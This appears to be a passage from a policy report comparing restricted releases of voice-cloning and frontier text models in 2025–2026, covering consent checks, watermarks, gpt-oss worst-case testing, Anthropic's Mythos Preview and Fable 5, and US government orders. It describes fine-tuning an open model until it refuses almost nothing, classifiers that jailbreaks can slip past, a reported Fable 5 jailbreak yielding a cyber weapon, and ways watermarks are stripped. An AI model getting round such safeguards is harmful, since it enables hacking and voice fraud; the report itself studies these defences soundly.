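Speechify switched off the old method, which cloned voices without a consent check, on 23 September, ten days after the date of the new version. It normally gives developers 12 months to adapt, but it called cloning without a check "a safety liability".

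However, Speechify did not apply the new rule to existing voices. Someone who cloned a colleague's voice in August by typing in her name could still use the clone in October. Requiring new consent for every old voice would have interrupted service for honest customers, some of whom might no longer have been able to reach the speaker. Speechify could have given customers a few months to get consent and then disabled any voices still unverified.

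### Watermarks and content credentials

Consent checks take place before a company creates a voice. Watermarks and content credentials help people recognize the generated audio afterwards.

A watermarking program adds a pattern of changes too small to hear throughout the audio. A detector programmed with the pattern searches a clip for it and calculates how likely a match is to occur by chance. Longer clips provide more evidence. A stronger pattern is easier to find after someone edits the audio, but it is also more likely to be audible.

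Google puts its SynthID watermark in every clip from its Gemini audio models, according to Constantin. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* describes SynthID as imperceptible and says it allows reliable detection, but this is Google's judgment of its own product.

Meta's Audiobox watermark survived ordinary edits, but the watermarks Kyutai tested did not survive Kyutai's codec. These results suggest that a watermark can withstand the changes its designers expected and still fail against one they did not. Neither result shows how SynthID would perform.

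Content credentials are a signed record attached to a file. Google uses the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When software creates a recording, it calculates a short digital fingerprint of the sound. It then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and details such as which program made the file. Other people can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes the recording, it no longer matches the fingerprint, and the check fails.

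Credentials can give a newspaper more information than a watermark, and a forger cannot easily alter them. But anybody can remove them by saving the sound to a new file without them or by re-recording it from a loudspeaker. A watermark may survive either method because it is part of the sound.

Watermarks and file credentials do not help much with the phone calls that worry people most. Google lets developers request speech in the format that North American telephone systems use. Its standard audio has 24,000 16-bit samples a second, while telephone audio can have 8,000 8-bit samples, one-sixth of the data. The lower sampling rate removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including any part of a watermark there. Credentials attached to a file would not reach the person who answers, because the call carries only sound.

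Even if the watermark survived, a grandmother's phone or network would have to check for it during the call. Her phone company would need detectors from every company whose model a fraudster might use, and would still miss speech from an open model that adds no watermark, so the absence of a watermark does not show that a caller is real. Watermarks are more useful to a journalist or investigator who has a recording and time to examine it, and could help them trace it to the company whose model produced it.

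### Getting access to the same companies' text models

OpenAI ended the waiting list for its text models in November 2021, and it likewise offers voices created from a description to all API customers. Cloning a voice from a recording also requires OpenAI to approve the customer and the speaker to consent. Google's cloning service adds only the consent requirement, so by late 2026 a company's extra caution about voices could amount to one additional recording. xAI's service adds a limit on location and, for automated use, an enterprise contract.

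Text models have no equivalent of the consent recording, although customers can supply something much like a reference sample. A customer can paste ten of a colleague's emails into a prompt and ask for an eleventh in the same style, without submitting proof that the colleague agreed. The result might be a draft the colleague asked for, or it might help someone defraud the accounts department.

Part of the reason may be how often consent would have to be checked. The furniture company needs one consent recording from its actor and can then use her voice for a million sentences. A firm using a text model may mention new people in every request, including colleagues, customers, politicians and authors. If each request required a one-minute check, a firm sending 10,000 a day would spend about 167 hours a day on consent. A voice customer that used all 20 of its places at OpenAI would spend 20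 minutes in total.

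## Text models held back too, and what each delay achieved, 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI published two gpt-oss text models, its first with open weights since GPT-2. It still let only selected partners clone voices with Voice Engine. But by summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back new text models, and the US government had forced one off the market.

### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would use it

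Anyone who downloads a text model can train its refusals away, so developers learn little about how criminals might use it by testing only the published version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made dangerous versions of gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

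The researchers first rewarded the larger of the two models for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one copy in biology and another in hacking. The biology copy learned to use a web browser and find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted in laboratory procedures. The hacking copy practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

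The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known biological threats. The hacking copy also scored below o3, and it never succeeded in simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges.

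According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could train the model to the High level, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

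The comparison with other open models was cautious, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same harmful training and so probably underestimated them. But a real attacker might have better training data and tools than OpenAI's researchers used. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added little to the one before. The Cornell credibility scores for GPT-2 had shown the same problem on a small scale six years earlier.

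A speech developer could run a similar test by giving engineers the budget a fraudster might have and asking them to restore voice cloning to a model published without its encoder. Neither Kyutai nor Mistral AI reported doing this before releasing its model without the encoder, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection leaving it out gives.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a text model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic feared that such abilities would soon spread to people who would use them to attack banks, hospitals or power grids.

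Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. A speech developer can keep a voice encoder private and publish the rest of the model, but Anthropic had no separate hacking component to withhold, so it could only choose who used the whole model.

Anthropic chose organizations that could repair important software. The 11 partners named in the announcement included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations got access. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

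The announcement described three flaws that the model had found and maintainers had since repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had let attackers remotely crash any computer running it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article on the launch, reported that 99% of the flaws the model had found still needed attention.

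Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it wanted to sell models of similar ability. It would first need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output, and it planned to try these on a less capable model. It gave no date and no score the safeguards had to reach, but promised to report on the project within 90 days.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical by 2 June. Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

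### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, so outside measurements matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit, two skills that people often confuse. An exploit uses a known flaw to crash a program or take it over. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the true figure could have been anywhere from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

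The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organizations that Epoch AI examined, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

Two other cases gave some support to this doubt. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, both of which still save human experts time.

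The seven-month lead also suggests roughly how long a restriction could be useful. At the previous rate of progress, another developer would have reached the same level of exploit writing around November 2026, but it took less than three months. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published in late June, reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one of the harder exploit tests while producing about a third as much output.

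### Fable 5 and the blocked function

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, describing its safeguards as robust enough for a general release. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. Anthropic may have completed its tests in between, but neither announcement includes a pass mark that outsiders could use to check the decision.

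Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It offered the Glasswing partners the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

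OpenAI did something similar with voices. All customers could use the general function, but only approved customers could use the risky one. A classifier is a weaker barrier than a missing encoder, because a user may be able to get past it by rewording a request (a jailbreak). A company can correct a classifier on its own servers at any time, though.

Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive to find. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

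The classifiers also affected honest users more than one would guess from the 5% figure. Anthropic was unsure which biological questions were dangerous, so it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, Opus 4.8. A biologist who paid for Fable 5 would often get answers from Opus 4.8 instead, though a novelist might never notice. Removing cloning from a speech model affects only people who want to clone a voice, while these restrictions affected people working throughout biology and chemistry.

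### The government steps in

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI at the start of June. It asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme was voluntary, and the order stated that it was not intended to require licences.

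Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a law professor, presents both. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It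 said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Outsiders could not settle this because the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But if Anthropic's description is right, the dispute was over a request that an honest programmer might make every day. It is as hard to tell a user's intentions from a request to repair code as it is to tell from a voice recording whether the speaker consented.

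The government lifted the order on 30 June, after weeks of talks about measures against misuse, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Fable 5 returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had announced.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and had concluded that the model did not reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability. In tests on two web browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws and some pieces of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI therefore planned an open launch.

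Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement a long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

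| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5 went on general sale | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline | The government barred foreign users, and Anthropic shut out everyone to comply |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 opened to about 20 companies | OpenAI, at the government's request |
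| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | Anthropic, once the government had lifted its order |
| 8 July | News broke that GPT-5.6 could launch broadly | The government, which gave OpenAI the go-ahead |

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies got early access to the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

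The administration completed its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the framework covered only closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempted American models with open weights.

The exemption for open models is hard to justify if the concern is how difficult a mistake is to correct. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer cannot recall published weights. The exemption makes more sense if open models are well behind closed ones, and it would become riskier if they caught up. Voice cloning appears to fall outside the framework, which selects models by their hacking ability.

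### Why hacking and impersonation led to different restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted text models after measuring what the models could do. OpenAI defines levels of danger, and Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its earlier models on standard tests. Speech developers also measured their models, but used the results to show quality. Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 private and published VibeVoice a year later. It never named a similarity score above which a voice model would be too dangerous to release.

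Without such a threshold, speech developers had no agreed way to decide when to start or stop being cautious. But a threshold also needs tests that can distinguish between models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on several older tests because both were close to the maximum, while harder tests showed a large gap between them. A voice test could have the same problem if nearly every clone fooled nearly every listener.

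The possible harms also differ in scale. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most of its new Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. A fraudster with a cloned voice usually deceives one family or one company at a time, although a recorded call can reach thousands.

Defenders can repair a software flaw before anyone attacks it, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Protection against cloned voices depends on banks and families changing their habits, which a company cannot make them do by withholding a voice model. A few months of restricted access can therefore achieve more against hacking than against impersonation, if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

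### Five delays compared

| Model | Did the developer publish conditions for the next step? | Did it gather and report evidence? | How soon could anyone use something comparable? | What did defenders do meanwhile? | Could the developer reverse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Factors it would weigh, but no thresholds | Yes, with four outside institutions | After six to nine months | Studied the text and built detectors | No, once each size was public |
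| Voicebox, 2023 | No | Tests of a detector, but none of misuse | At once as a paid service, and within about two years as a download | Nothing clearly linked to the delay | Nothing to reverse, as Meta released no model |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | A consent check and a list of blocked voices, but no date | Descriptions of partners' projects, but no measurements | At once as a paid service, and by mid-2025 as a download | Some institutions still relied on voice checks in 2025 | Yes |
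| VibeVoice, 2025 | An impossible condition, later dropped | It reported misuse but gave no details | At once, because copies stayed online | Nothing reported | No |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Better safeguards, but no pass mark | Yes, and outsiders tested the model | After about three months, with safeguards | Found over 10,000 serious flaws and repaired some | Yes |

The times for the voice models are rough estimates, because nobody seems to have compared Voicebox or Voice Engine directly with the open models that followed. The three months for Mythos Preview ended when OpenAI got permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. But GPT-5.6 had safeguards against hacking, so a criminal could not simply use it instead. Anthropic itself forecast that many other companies would have similar models between December 2026 and June 2027.

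#### Voice checks at banks

In March 2024, OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices as a security check. Sixteen months later, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorize large transfers. He called this crazy and said AI had defeated most ways of proving identity other than passwords.

The remark shows that some institutions had not acted on OpenAI's advice, but not how many. There appears to be no public count of the banks or government agencies that have dropped voice checks since 2024. Even if many had, it would be hard to credit the delay, because ElevenLabs gave banks as much reason to change their systems as did OpenAI's model, which hardly anyone could use.

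OpenAI could have made the delay more useful by giving banks supervised access to Voice Engine and publishing how often it fooled their security systems. A bank that saw its own system fail would have had a stronger reason to replace it than one that read a general warning. Anthropic did something similar when it let companies search their own software for flaws.

#### Repairs under Project Glasswing

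Anthropic's June report gives the number of serious flaws that partners found (10,000) but not the number they repaired. It also states that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slowest part of the work. The figure is therefore better evidence of the model's usefulness than of how much safer the delay made software.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that partners know of 10,000 flaws and can repair 50 a day. After 90 days they will have repaired 4,500. Finding another 10,000 flaws in that time would not change that total, but doubling the repair rate would raise it to 9,000. Once repairs are the bottleneck, a longer delay or more programmers will help, but a better search will help only if it shows which flaws to repair first.

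Anthropic responded by shifting some of its help from finding flaws to repairing them. Many partners used Mythos Preview to write repairs and to check new software before release. A repair protects users only after they install it, which can take much longer on hospital equipment than on a phone. The number of repairs installed would be the best measure of what the delay achieved.

The restriction on hacking abilities continued after Fable 5 went on sale. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. This replaced a list of invited companies with an application process, much as OpenAI had let more customers apply for Custom Voices after a small trial. Both developers checked customers because they could not judge a customer's intention from the request.

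### Arguments for and against staged release

Critics of the restriction on Mythos Preview repeated a complaint from 2019. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the model, and who wanted to know how much people had helped the model find the flaws. The AI Security Institute's tests and the mixed reports from partners partly answer this complaint, but Anthropic had given those organizations access, and researchers without access still could not repeat the work.

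A restriction can also keep a useful tool from defenders. Signers of a protest against the government's order on Fable 5 argued that the order weakened American defenders while doing little to limit their opponents (*Lessons Being Learned with Fable*). They listed other models they believed had similar abilities, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. Their argument is strong against the order, which removed a model that already had safeguards, but weaker against Anthropic's decision in April, because Epoch AI found that the model restricted then was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

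Anthropic's own approach also left out most defenders. In June, the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organizations had access to Mythos Preview or would soon get it. Large companies got access first, partly because so many people depend on their software. Small companies with their own code had to wait, although criminals could attack them just as easily.

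Supporters of the restriction did not need to show that Mythos Preview was unique, because a head start for defenders has value even if everyone gets the same ability later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, described Project Glasswing as "differential access", which means giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it (IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*). Epoch AI thought that wide access to such abilities would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

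Some supporters of restricting the model were more confident in the policy than in the facts behind it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a reply to claims that the presenter had been too alarmist, Wiblin put the chance of exaggeration at about even. Even with that uncertainty, restricting a model for a few months can be sensible, because a developer can correct excessive caution by releasing the model but cannot undo an attack. The case weakens over time, since the restriction continues to disadvantage honest users and rivals catch up.

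The sharpest criticism was of the government's role. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary scheme was really an approval requirement. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary version of the licensing that the administration had always opposed, and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use of its models.

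Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, described how secret rules could be abused in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release to help a competitor. Conner did not claim that either had happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

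Many of these critics did not want developers to decide alone either. Conner wanted Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Rozenshtein also called for a law with clear standards. Anthropic disputed the order against Fable 5 but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process.

Their proposals would fill the gap throughout the table's second column. None of the four developers published a condition that would have committed it to release a model or keep it private. A law could require developers to publish one in advance, along with a deadline and an independent check. For a hacking model, the condition might be a score on safeguard tests or the share of known flaws repaired. For a voice model, it might be the share of unauthorized cloning attempts that a consent check stops,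 which OpenAI could have measured with its first ten partners.
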